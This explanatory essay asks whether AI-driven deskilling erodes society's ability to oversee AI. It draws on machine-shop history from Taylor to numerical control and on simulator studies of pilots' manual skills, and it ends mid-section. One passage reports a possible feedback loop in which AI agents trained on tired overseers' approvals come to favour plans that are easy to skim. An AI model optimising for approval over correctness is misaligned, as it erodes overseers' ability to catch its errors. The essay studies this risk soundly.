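# Does workplace deskilling by AI weaken society's collective ability to oversee it?

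## How lost skill at work could weaken oversight of AI

Companies and public bodies that hand work to an AI system usually keep a person to review what it produces. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 article on the World Economic Forum's site that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and writes none. The lawyer still reads and signs off every contract, but may have lost some of the feel for what is missing from one, which comes from having drafted hundreds. If something similar is happening to radiologists, programmers and accountants, society could become worse at noticing when AI is wrong, even though a person still approves each piece of work.

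Researchers have measured only parts of this proposed chain of effects, and only in a few occupations. Several of its steps are in dispute.

### Skill in doing and skill in judging

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person or an occupation once had, because a machine or a new division of work has removed the practice. The lawyer is an example. Earlier juniors at the firm learned to judge contracts by drafting them. If the AI does the drafting, a junior who joins after it arrives may never learn to judge them, which is called never-skilling. Berzin and Topol introduced the two terms together for medicine, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, along with "mis-skilling", the learning of bad habits from an AI's errors.

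Deskilling is easier to notice than never-skilling because people start to fail tests they used to pass. It also has a remedy that is simple to state: *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, proposes bringing back the practice. Newcomers have no earlier scores to compare against, so never-skilling can go unnoticed until the experienced people retire. Upskilling, a gain in people's own skill or in the skill their jobs require that follows the adoption of a technology, can happen to the same person at the same time as deskilling. The lawyer might spend the saved hours negotiating, and become a better negotiator but a worse judge of drafts.

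The skill that matters most for oversight is checking skill, the ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated aid. A lawyer who no longer drafts will still catch a wrong date or a misspelt name, but may not notice that a necessary indemnity clause is missing, since nothing on the page points to its absence. Gan and Gan (2026) build their account in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* on this difference between kinds of error, and ask an organisation to name the error it must detect before it claims that its staff can detect it.

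They also separate execution, which is producing a first version of some work, from evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. The distinction comes from an earlier study of 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Those descriptions list what jobs involve but don't measure how well people do them, so they cannot show whether people who stop executing also become worse at evaluating. Some evaluation needs little skill in execution, since anyone can see that a program crashes. Judging whether a working program will fail under unusual conditions takes skill closer to that needed to write it.

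Lost skill is easy to confuse with automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss what it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Neither the extra effort nor the attitude changes what a person knows how to do. Telling the two problems apart requires measuring how well people do the task without the aid. The difference matters because practice can restore a lost skill, but Gan and Gan report from earlier research that training and instructions have not prevented automation bias, and that experts show it too.

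### Three levels of oversight

Oversight means monitoring an AI system, judging its work, and being able to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on computer science, psychology and law, defines oversight as a deliberate activity that is effective to the extent that it reduces harm. A person's presence alone does not meet that standard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

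Oversight takes place at three levels:

- A worker checks an output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- An organisation checks its systems. A hospital's safety officers, for example, watch whether a diagnostic tool's errors grow over the months, and can restrict it to certain patients.
- Public bodies and outsiders check the companies that develop AI. They include regulators, courts, academic researchers and independent testers.

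Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight, and add a compliance layer for enforcing rules and contracts. Distributed oversight is oversight spread in this way across many independent people and bodies.

Each level requires different knowledge. The radiologist must be able to read scans, the safety officer must understand error statistics, and a regulator of AI developers must understand how companies train and test models. We therefore can't infer much about the regulator's skill directly from a radiologist getting worse at reading scans. But the levels depend on one another for information. If radiologists stop correcting a tool's mistakes, the safety officers see few corrections in the record and may conclude that the tool is doing well.

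Developers can be misled in the same way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate these agents. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently, the approval counts as a success, and training then favours plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues consider this mechanism plausible but do not measure it.

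### The argument in four links

*The oversight paradox* describes the central worry, which is that people build and keep the competence to oversee an AI system through practice that the AI then takes over. Better AI can therefore weaken oversight. Lisanne Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial automation in 1983. The World Economic Forum article adds automation bias and a gap in the law. Legislation such as the EU AI Act can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person will know when to.

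The article also stresses how fast AI has improved. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 percent correctly. The best GPT-4 baseline scored 39 percent in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94 percent. These figures show that models overtook experts on exam questions, but they aren't evidence that any expert got worse. An overseer can fall behind an AI system without losing any skill, and more practice might not close that gap, so this problem is best treated separately from deskilling.

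Taken step by step, the argument that deskilling weakens society's oversight has four links:

1. AI removes practice.
2. Less practice weakens checking skill.
3. Oversight depends on that skill.
4. The losses add up across society, and nothing elsewhere makes them good.

The argument needs all four. Each of them can also fail while the others hold.

Whether AI removes practice depends a lot on how people use it. A lawyer whose AI drafts contracts loses the practice of drafting them. Turner, interviewed in an article from JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, sees deskilling where AI substitutes for mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where it works as a scaffold that requires effort. For example, an AI that asks a trainee for a diagnosis before showing its own adds practice.

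Older research supports the claim that less practice leads to weaker checking. Studies of skill retention, which Gan and Gan summarise, found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster than physical ones. These losses can accumulate even if each decision to delegate is sensible. The usual answer is that people can keep a skill without routine work, through simulation or set exercises, for example. Evidence about AI in particular is also thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists one contested observational study in medicine, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It adds that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they may have become less capable without it.

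Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight depends on workers' skill because someone who steps in when automation fails needs solid knowledge of the work. They sum up their position in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". But skill is only one of the things that oversight needs. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that did fieldwork on AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, lists four: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention. An organisation could improve the last three with better logs and tighter permissions, and its oversight might be better overall even if its staff knew less. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, but doubt that any interface can cure the fatigue of approving an agent's requests all day.

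*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the claim that losses of skill add up across society. Lovett treats a profession's expertise as a commons, a resource that everyone draws on and nobody owns. A firm that replaces its entry-level staff with AI keeps all the savings, but years later every organisation that hires from the profession has fewer experts to choose from. In the meantime, the experts already trained continue to check AI's work competently, so the profession looks healthy. Lovett expects this only where AI does the work that beginners used to learn from, schooling cannot easily replace that work, and firms hire from a shared pool. Nursing and the building trades are less exposed because beginners there learn largely through physical practice.

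Lovett presents the depletion of whole professions as a prediction, not an observation, and allows that institutions may prevent it, as communities have often prevented the overuse of fisheries and pastures. The prediction also assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight in work where errors are serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more sceptical, calling society-wide effects of this kind "highly speculative" and noting that researchers lack methods for detecting or measuring them.

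### From individual skill to collective oversight

Even a well-measured fall in individual skill does not show that collective oversight has weakened. Suppose a reviewer used to catch half of all errors and, after some years with an AI aid, catches 40 percent without it. If the employer now has three such reviewers read each item independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a given error is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. That is higher than the 50 percent a single reviewer used to catch, even though each reviewer has become worse.

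The result assumes that the three people miss errors independently. If they all look only where the same AI aid directs them, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the figure will move back towards 40 percent. Three people who have each kept half of their old skill may therefore be a good safeguard or a poor one, depending on how much their remaining skills overlap.

Besides adding reviewers, a profession can compensate for lost skill by leaving difficult checks to a few specialists who practise constantly. Software can test for errors that people used to look for by eye. Schools can also change what they teach. When calculators reached classrooms in the 1960s, many people feared that pupils' arithmetic would suffer, but according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the fears proved unfounded because education adapted. The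 paper also notes a concern that the comparison is imperfect, because AI extends to judgement and interpretation, the abilities schools shifted towards teaching after calculators arrived.

Oversight can also weaken without any loss of skill, if each overseer has more to check. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to reach decisions, rose by only 31.9 percent, so each had 14.1 submissions to handle instead of 11.6, and less attention to give each one. To establish a collective decline in skill, a study would therefore have to examine which problems the whole oversight system catches with AI assistance and which it would still catch without it.

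### Whether understanding gathers in few hands

The four links often come with a separate claim that the remaining understanding is becoming concentrated in a few organisations, above all the companies that develop AI. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of the EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models and must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that much of what developers know about their products remains proprietary, and that commercial considerations often make it hard to share.

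Neither observation is evidence of deskilling. A regulator who never knew how a company trains its models has not lost a skill. Skill could also decline across a whole profession without anyone else gaining it. Deskilling and the concentration of expertise can occur together where companies turn workers' know-how into company-owned software, a worry that goes back to Harry Braverman's 1974 thesis that managers used machinery and the division of labour to take control of skilled work. A small group of experts may keep detection high after most workers have lost the skill, but if those experts all work for AI developers, regulators and courts will have few people to consult who can contradict a developer's account of its own system.

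## The machine shop: from Taylor's experiments to numerical control

Long before AI, people worried that machines and managers would take the skill out of work. Historians and sociologists have studied this closely in machine shops, where machinists cut metal parts on lathes, drills and milling machines. Around 1900, managers in some shops began to make decisions that machinists used to make, and in the 1950s programmers began to write out the tools' movements in advance. This history bears on three of the four links: whether new technology removes practice, whether oversight depends on the skill of the people at the machines, and whether losses add up across society. It offers only weak evidence on the fourth, between practice and checking skill, because the researchers did not test how well machinists caught errors before and after the changes.

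### Taylor's formulas and the planning office

A machinist starting a job on a lathe has to choose a cutting speed, which is how fast the metal passes the tool, and a feed, which is how far the tool advances with each turn of the work. Cutting too slowly wastes time, and cutting too fast ruins the tool. Machinists made these choices from experience and from what older machinists told them. In 1880 Frederick Winslow Taylor, who worked at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, began experiments to find the best speeds and feeds. He expected them to take six months. According to his *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), they went on for about 26 years, produced records of between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments, and turned more than 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips.

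Taylor concluded that the right speed depends on twelve variables. For nine of them he gave the size of the effect:

| Variable | Slowest case | Fastest case | Fastest speed relative to slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal being cut | Semi-hardened steel or chilled iron | Very soft, low-carbon steel | 100 |
| Steel of the tool | Tempered carbon steel | Best high-speed steel | 7 |
| Shape of the cutting edge | Thread tool | Broad-nosed tool | 6 |
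| Thickness of the shaving | 3/16 inch | 1/64 inch | 3.5 |
| Cooling | Dry | Heavy stream of water | 1.41 |
| Depth of cut | 1/2 inch | 1/8 inch | 1.36 |
| Time between regrindings | 90 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.20 |
| Vibration | Tool chatters | Tool runs smoothly | 1.15 |
| Lip angle of the tool | 68 degrees | 61 degrees | 1.023 |

The other three are the diameter of the work, the pressure of the shaving on the tool, and the power and speed settings of the machine.

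To measure the effect of one variable, Taylor had to hold the other eleven constant. He described the procedure in a 1906 address to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, excerpted in *Machine Work Study* (2020). His team made a set of identical tools and ran each for 20 minutes at a steady speed, a little faster each time, until they found the speed that completely ruined a tool in 20 minutes. They then changed one thing, such as the thickness of the shaving, and repeated the runs with fresh tools. Finally, they plotted the speeds and looked for a formula that fitted the curve. Taylor took about 14 years to settle on the 20-minute ruining speed as his measure.

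One of the simplest formulas is V = 90/T^(1/8), where V is the cutting speed and T is the number of minutes the tool must last. If a shop regrinds its tools every 20 minutes instead of every 90, V rises by a factor of (90/20)^(1/8), or about 1.2, as in the table. Most of the formulas were harder to use. Taylor estimated that a good mathematician would need two to six hours to work out the speed and feed for one job, which was usually longer than the job took. Around 1900, at the Bethlehem Steel Company, his group made a special slide rule with which even a mechanic who knew no mathematics could find the answer in less than half a minute.

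Taylor took only part of this knowledge from the machinists. He did write that managers should collect the workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules, but many of the results of his experiments were new to everyone. For example, machinists had let a trickle of water fall on the work to improve its finish, and Taylor found that a heavy stream aimed at the chip let them cut steel up to 40 percent faster.

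Machinists did lose the power to decide how to cut each job. The slide rule could have stayed at the lathe, and Taylor reported that machinists in some shops used one every day. But in *Shop Management* (1903), he gave the slide rules to a planning department and wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". A planning clerk filled in an instruction card for each job, with the number of cuts, the depth, speed and feed of each, and the time allowed. This let the company hire cheaper workers. Among the men on Taylor's bonus system at Bethlehem, about 95 percent of those on the roughing machines, which take off most of the metal, had started as labourers, compared with about 25 percent of those on the finishing machines, where accuracy matters more.

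Taylor kept some skilled checkers on the shop floor. An inspector judged the quality of the finished work, and a "speed boss" made sure the men followed their cards. If a man doubted that he could do a job in the time allowed, the speed boss might have to do it in front of him. The skill of checking work therefore survived in specialised jobs, while most of the men running the machines needed less of it than before.

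Taylor's evidence that the system worked is about output. In one shop, he used a machine that a first-class mechanic had run for ten to twelve years and did the same kinds of work two and a half to nine times as fast. This is his own account of a method he was promoting. He also changed the machine's drive pulleys and reshaped the tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the formulas.

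### Braverman on planning and execution

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman treats Taylor's programme as an unusually frank statement of what managers in a capitalist economy try to do. In his reading, managers first gather workers' knowledge, then keep the planning for themselves and leave workers to carry it out, and finally use their monopoly of the knowledge to control each step of the work. Braverman also gives an economic motive, taken from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage: an employer who splits a skilled job into parts has to pay a skilled wage only for the parts that need skill. Bethlehem's former labourers fit Braverman's account well.

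Braverman thought the process was general, writing that capitalism "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist" (quoted in Kunst, 2019, *Deskilling among manufacturing production workers*). If he was right, the consequences for oversight would be serious, because a worker who has only followed instruction cards has little basis for judging whether a card is wrong.

The historian David Noble, who shared much of Braverman's outlook, criticised him in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) for mistaking managers' plans for evidence of what happened in their shops. In the 1940s, decades after Taylor, machinists were still setting their own pace and ignoring their superintendents' targets. Noble's own work follows the automatic machine tool from its design to its use by machinists.

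### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Factories had long used automatic machines that made one part in huge numbers. Machine tools were harder to automate because a shop might use the same lathe for many different parts, a few dozen at a time. After the Second World War, engineers wanted a machine that would follow instructions on a tape, so that a shop could switch to a new part by changing the tape. They found it fairly easy to build controls that could read a tape, but harder to get the instructions onto it.

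Record-playback solved it by recording a machinist at work. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes a version that Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the system recorded the machine's motions on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape repeated the motions to within a thousandth of an inch. The tape also captured small adjustments that the machinist made without thinking, a form of tacit knowledge. Companies now do something similar when they train AI models on the work of skilled staff. The designers also wanted users to be able to erase mistakes, cut out the pauses in which the machinist stopped to measure, and play back a slow recording at a higher speed. The 1947 version could not yet play recordings faster, and at first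 the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting them.

Numerical control did not need a machinist to demonstrate the work. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed the first machine in 1952. A programmer described the part mathematically from its blueprint, worked out the cutting tool's path along as many as five axes, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of instructions. The programmer then put the instructions on a tape as a numerical code, which the controls turned into electrical signals.

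The two methods differed in when people found mistakes. With record-playback, the machinist corrected them while making the first part, so the finished tape recorded the making of a good part. A numerical-control programmer had to imagine every cut in advance, test the finished tape on a machine, and then correct the code.

Neither method removed the need for a person at the machine during later runs, because tools wear, castings vary and metal springs back when the operator unclamps it. Noble found that most of the designers of both methods had underestimated this. GE's engineers also hoped that record-playback would let a few outstanding machinists do the work of many, with lower-paid operators running the recordings. Machinists would still have had a role, though, because each new part needed a new recording.

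### Why numerical control won

GE stopped promoting record-playback around 1949, and numerical control became the standard. Noble gives several reasons, some of them technical. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curves too complex for any machinist to cut by hand, so record-playback could not copy them. GE's system also added small errors during both recording and playback. Holmes thought GE had put buyers off by failing to demonstrate a complete working system. GE showed the system mainly to machine tool makers, and Holmes's superior, Harry Palmer, believed the shops that might have wanted it never heard about it.

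Public money helped numerical control too, while record-playback had no sponsor comparable to the Air Force. Between 1949 and 1959, the Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control. It also paid to install more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories and covered the cost of learning to use them.

Noble puts most weight on managers' wish for control. One person who saw GE's demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Earl Troup, a GE engineer who worked with customers, told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds, feeds and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management. The timing fits this explanation. Machinists had led the union to victory in a 1946 strike at Schenectady, and GE was trying to regain authority in its shops while Holmes and Peaslee were building their system. A 1968 study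 by Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's trade unions, found that machinists had kept both their old pay scale and control of the process in shops that used record-playback or other forms of manual programming.

These interviews are good evidence that managerial control mattered to people who designed and sold the machines, but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. The engineers were speaking decades later, and the Air Force's money and demand for complex parts could have been enough for numerical control to be adopted. Noble replies that more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs were within a machinist's abilities, so most shops did not need what the Air Force wanted. He also acknowledges that he stresses managerial control because other histories tend to leave it out.

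### Who could correct a bad program

Numerical control generally did not turn machinists into button-pushers, though many managers had expected it to. Companies that put unskilled people on the machines soon found that a faulty program or a worn tool could ruin an expensive part, or the machine itself. They often put skilled operators back. Noble describes operators who slowed a cut by hand, adjusted for tool wear and corrected programming errors. They also used the same controls to set their own pace, often running machines at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed feed. Some managers responded by locking the controls, and then had trouble producing good parts.

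At a plant in Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why operators did not write their own simple programs. The managers said that operators couldn't understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators often read the punched tape to see what the machine was about to do and to catch programming errors before they spoiled the work. The managers conceded this, and one admitted that they did not want operators to do the programming. These operators had some of the skill needed to check the program, but their job gave them no authority over it.

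GE's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, gave operators more authority for a time. In 1968 its numerically controlled lathes had become a bottleneck, and managers proposed a Pilot Program to learn how to use them better. The program covered seven machines and 21 operators on three shifts, with three lead workers and no foremen, and paid a 10 percent bonus. Operators were to take on much of the tape-reading and troubleshooting and attend regular classes in numerical control. The company asked the union, "Should we make the hourly people button-pushers or responsible people?" and said it did not know the answer.

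The union had reason to be wary. GE was ending piecework at the same time, which would cut some members' earnings. The company also turned down the union's request for figures on scrap and machine downtime from before the experiment, saying they weren't available, so outsiders could not easily check what the programme achieved. In his 1979 essay, Noble describes an experiment that is almost certainly this one, and reports that morale rose while scrap, absenteeism and staff turnover fell. Managers ended the programme after a few years, saying that the union's wish to extend it to other parts of the plant would make it too expensive. A union official who had supported the programme thought the company was losing control over its workforce.

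By the late 1970s Lynn had newer machines with built-in computers that operators could have used to edit programs directly. The company allowed only supervisors and programmers to do so, and often kept the controls locked. When a program failed on the second or third shift, after the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. If the operator had to run a faulty program unchanged, the parts came out faulty.

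A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had about as many employees as Lynn, made similar products and used the same types of machine. Operators there routinely edited the programs, adding or removing operations, changing their order, and sometimes rewriting the whole structure. After finishing a batch, they produced a corrected tape, which went into the factory's library once a programmer had approved it. Every operator had training in programming, and most of the programmers had learned to program while they were still machine operators. One of them told Noble that the operator usually knew best how to adapt a program to the machine.

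Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway because its powerful union had hired its own computer scientists and elected a "data shop steward" to examine new systems. Noble does not give defect rates for the two plants, so we cannot tell how many more errors the Norwegians caught. But the comparison shows that the machines' design did not determine who could correct a program. It also suggests that oversight requires more than skill. At Lynn, an operator could notice an error and be unable to fix it, and more training would not have helped while the controls stayed locked.

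### Whether the workforce as a whole lost skill

Noble studied large plants, many of them in the aircraft industry. In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an objection from B. Kuttner, who ran a company that supplied computer systems to toolmakers. Kuttner argued that the typical user of numerical control was a small job shop, which makes short runs of parts to order. Among tool-and-die companies, 90 percent had fewer than fifty employees and more than half had fewer than ten. In such shops the same machinist planned the cuts and ran the machine, and Kuttner had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He called this the opposite of deskilling, though he accepted that aerospace plants had separated planning from running the machines.

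Kuttner also said that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, disputed that figure with a 1983 industry survey, which found 60 percent of numerically controlled machines in plants with more than a hundred employees. The other 40 percent or so were in smaller plants, and the smallest plants' share was growing. Kuttner's experience was therefore probably common, but not the general rule he thought it was. Fallows agreed with Kuttner in part, and found Noble's history of the machines more convincing than the suggestion that automation almost inevitably deskills.

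Sociologists argued more broadly that studies of the workforce as a whole did not show the general fall in skill that Braverman's thesis seemed to predict. Kenneth Spenner made this argument in a 1983 review, and Paul Attewell and William Form made it in separate articles in 1987. In 1989, Paul Adler and Bryan Borys reviewed the research on numerical control and argued that the technology tended to raise the skill that jobs required.

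Economic historians have found deskilling in narrower groups. In *Deskilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode analysed a US Department of Labor study from 1899 that compared hand and machine production. They found that steam and other mechanical power caused only 7 to 15 percent of the deskilling they observed. A larger share was associated with the division of labour, meaning bigger workshops and a different allocation of tasks among workers. Taylor's instruction cards are an example of how an employer can reduce the skill a job requires largely by reorganising it.

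Kunst compared craft workers in manufacturing, who understand many stages of production, with machine operators and other production workers. Across 86 countries, the average wage advantage of craft workers fell from about 37 percentage points in the 1950s to about 9 in the 2000s. In 44 countries with suitable data, the average ratio of craft workers to other production workers fell from 4.9 around 1974 to 1.4 around 2009. Together, these declines suggest that employers wanted less of the craft workers' skill. They don't show whether the remaining craft workers had become worse at their jobs, or at spotting a bad part.

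Both sides can be right because they measure different things. A hypothetical factory has 80 machinists with four years of training each and 20 clerks with one year each, for an average of 3.4 years. After automating, it has 50 machine operators with two years of training each and 50 programmers, engineers and technicians with five. The average has risen slightly, to 3.5 years, although the people running the machines have half the training the machinists had. A researcher who follows the occupation will find deskilling, while one who surveys the whole factory will find slight upskilling. Spenner's review made the same distinction between changes in what a job involves and changes in how many people hold each kind of job.

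Braverman anticipated this in another passage that Kunst quotes, where he accepted that the average scientific content of work had risen and asked whether it was spreading evenly or polarising. Kunst's results suggest polarisation in manufacturing, since the new skilled tasks that automation created seem to have gone mainly to white-collar staff. The studies of the whole workforce are good evidence against the claim that work in general needs less skill, but not against the claim that production workers lost their skills.

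### Knowledge that disappears and knowledge that changes hands

Oversight depends less on average skill than on whether someone who can detect an error is in a position to do so. Much of the machinists' knowledge passed to other people. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, listed what a numerical-control programmer had to understand: cutting speed, cutting force, tool life, depth of cut, feed, the shape of the cutting edge, vibration and more. This is close to Taylor's list of variables. Decisions about them had moved from machinists to a planning office, and then to programmers.

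Knowledge has disappeared from an organisation if nobody left there could find a given error without the machine. The remedy is to retrain people, which may take years. If the knowledge has only moved to other people, somebody can still find the error, but that person may be at home, as Lynn's programmers were at night, or may have written the faulty program and be slow to doubt it. In that case, better staffing or letting operators edit programs would help more than retraining.

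A transfer can also leave fewer people with the knowledge. The Air Force promoted a programming language called APT, which needed large computers and highly trained programmers. Only members of a consortium had a say in its development, and most metalworking firms could not afford to join. Some companies made programmers sign for the APT manuals and forbade them to take the manuals home or discuss them with outsiders. Unlike machinists, these programmers could not take all of their skill with them when they changed jobs.

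Some of the machinists' knowledge, such as the feel for a worn tool or a casting that has shifted in its clamp, never reached the programmers. Operators passed it on informally at work. Noble complained that companies were shortening or abolishing apprenticeships while citing a shortage of skilled machinists as a reason to automate. Kongsberg's programmers had run machines before they wrote programs for them. Programmers who come straight from a classroom can learn the formulas just as well, but they may be slower to notice when a formula is wrong for the metal on the machine.

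## The airline cockpit: keeping skill by requiring practice

Automation now does most of the flying on an airliner, but the pilots must still be able to take over when it fails. Researchers have measured how well airline pilots fly in simulators with the automation switched off. Nobody did this for machinists, so aviation offers a better test of the second link, between practice and skill at checking. It also bears on the first link, because automation has removed much of pilots' routine practice, and on the fourth, because regulators have tried to make up for this loss by requiring some practice.

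### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants. It describes how a designer may see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

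Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. An expert who has only been watching the process for some time may control it like a beginner. Experts also usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

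Diagnosing a fault raises the same difficulty. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn to diagnose faults by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. In an early description of never-skilling, Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

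Watching the system is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The computer may also process more factors, and faster, than any person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and it would be impossible even if operators lost no skill.

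Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than fixed responses to particular faults. The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn least from the job itself.

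### Skill and awareness of the situation

People who stop controlling a process may also lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge described manual operators arriving in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's state. Even a skilled operator lacks that feel when they have to take over suddenly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Gan and Gan, citing a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris, distinguish this loss of awareness from a loss of practised skill.

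A captain who returns from a rest break just as the autopilot fails may fly well but not know which way the aircraft is about to turn. That captain needs better displays or more warning, while one who has followed every turn but flies badly by hand needs practice. A test can distinguish these problems by giving pilots time to get their bearings before it begins, so that any remaining errors are more likely to reflect poor flying skill.

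### Flying without the automation

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator with a co-pilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, and tested hand-flying separately from the thinking that goes with it.

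The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. While descending towards the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows how to steer, they missed 15 percent of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8 percent under full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

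The pilots did worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along a programmed route, and asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

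The third test comes closest to checking a machine. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

| Fault | Noticed something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
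| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but they had more trouble working out what it was and responding before it affected the flight. In the airspeed test, half of them triggered the stall warning between four and 13 times. An organisation that checks only whether its staff can spot a problem might therefore overrate them.

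These results are weaker evidence of lost skill than they first appear, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who had flown with less automation. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating. But a wandering mind during the test could also cause errors in a pilot whose skill was intact. Practice did not reliably help. Pilots who sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on the three faults, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

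### Recent practice and total experience

If practice maintains skill, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than those who have not. Ebbatson (2009) tested this with 66 pilots from one airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, whose main results appeared in a journal in 2010. Each pilot flew an approach in a Boeing 737-300 simulator with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. The simulator held the aircraft in place until the pilot was ready, which reduced the out-of-the-loop problem.

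An examiner judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the other 22 percent were weaker but tolerable. Total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation between recent approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, a moderate relationship that accounts for about a fifth of the differences in speed variation between pilots. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations may be due to chance.

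The pilots had partly chosen how much to practise, which complicates the result. A confident pilot may switch off the autopilot more often because hand-flying already comes easily. Comparing short-haul and long-haul crews reduces this problem, because how often they land depends mostly on their schedules. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the study at random, so the sample was not made up mainly of the keenest pilots.

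On average, the captains had about 15,000 flying hours and had made 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, while the first officers had about 3,400 hours and had made 16.6 landings. When flying by hand, seven captains (26 percent) went outside the limits for a pilot's licence test, compared with two first officers (7 percent). But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

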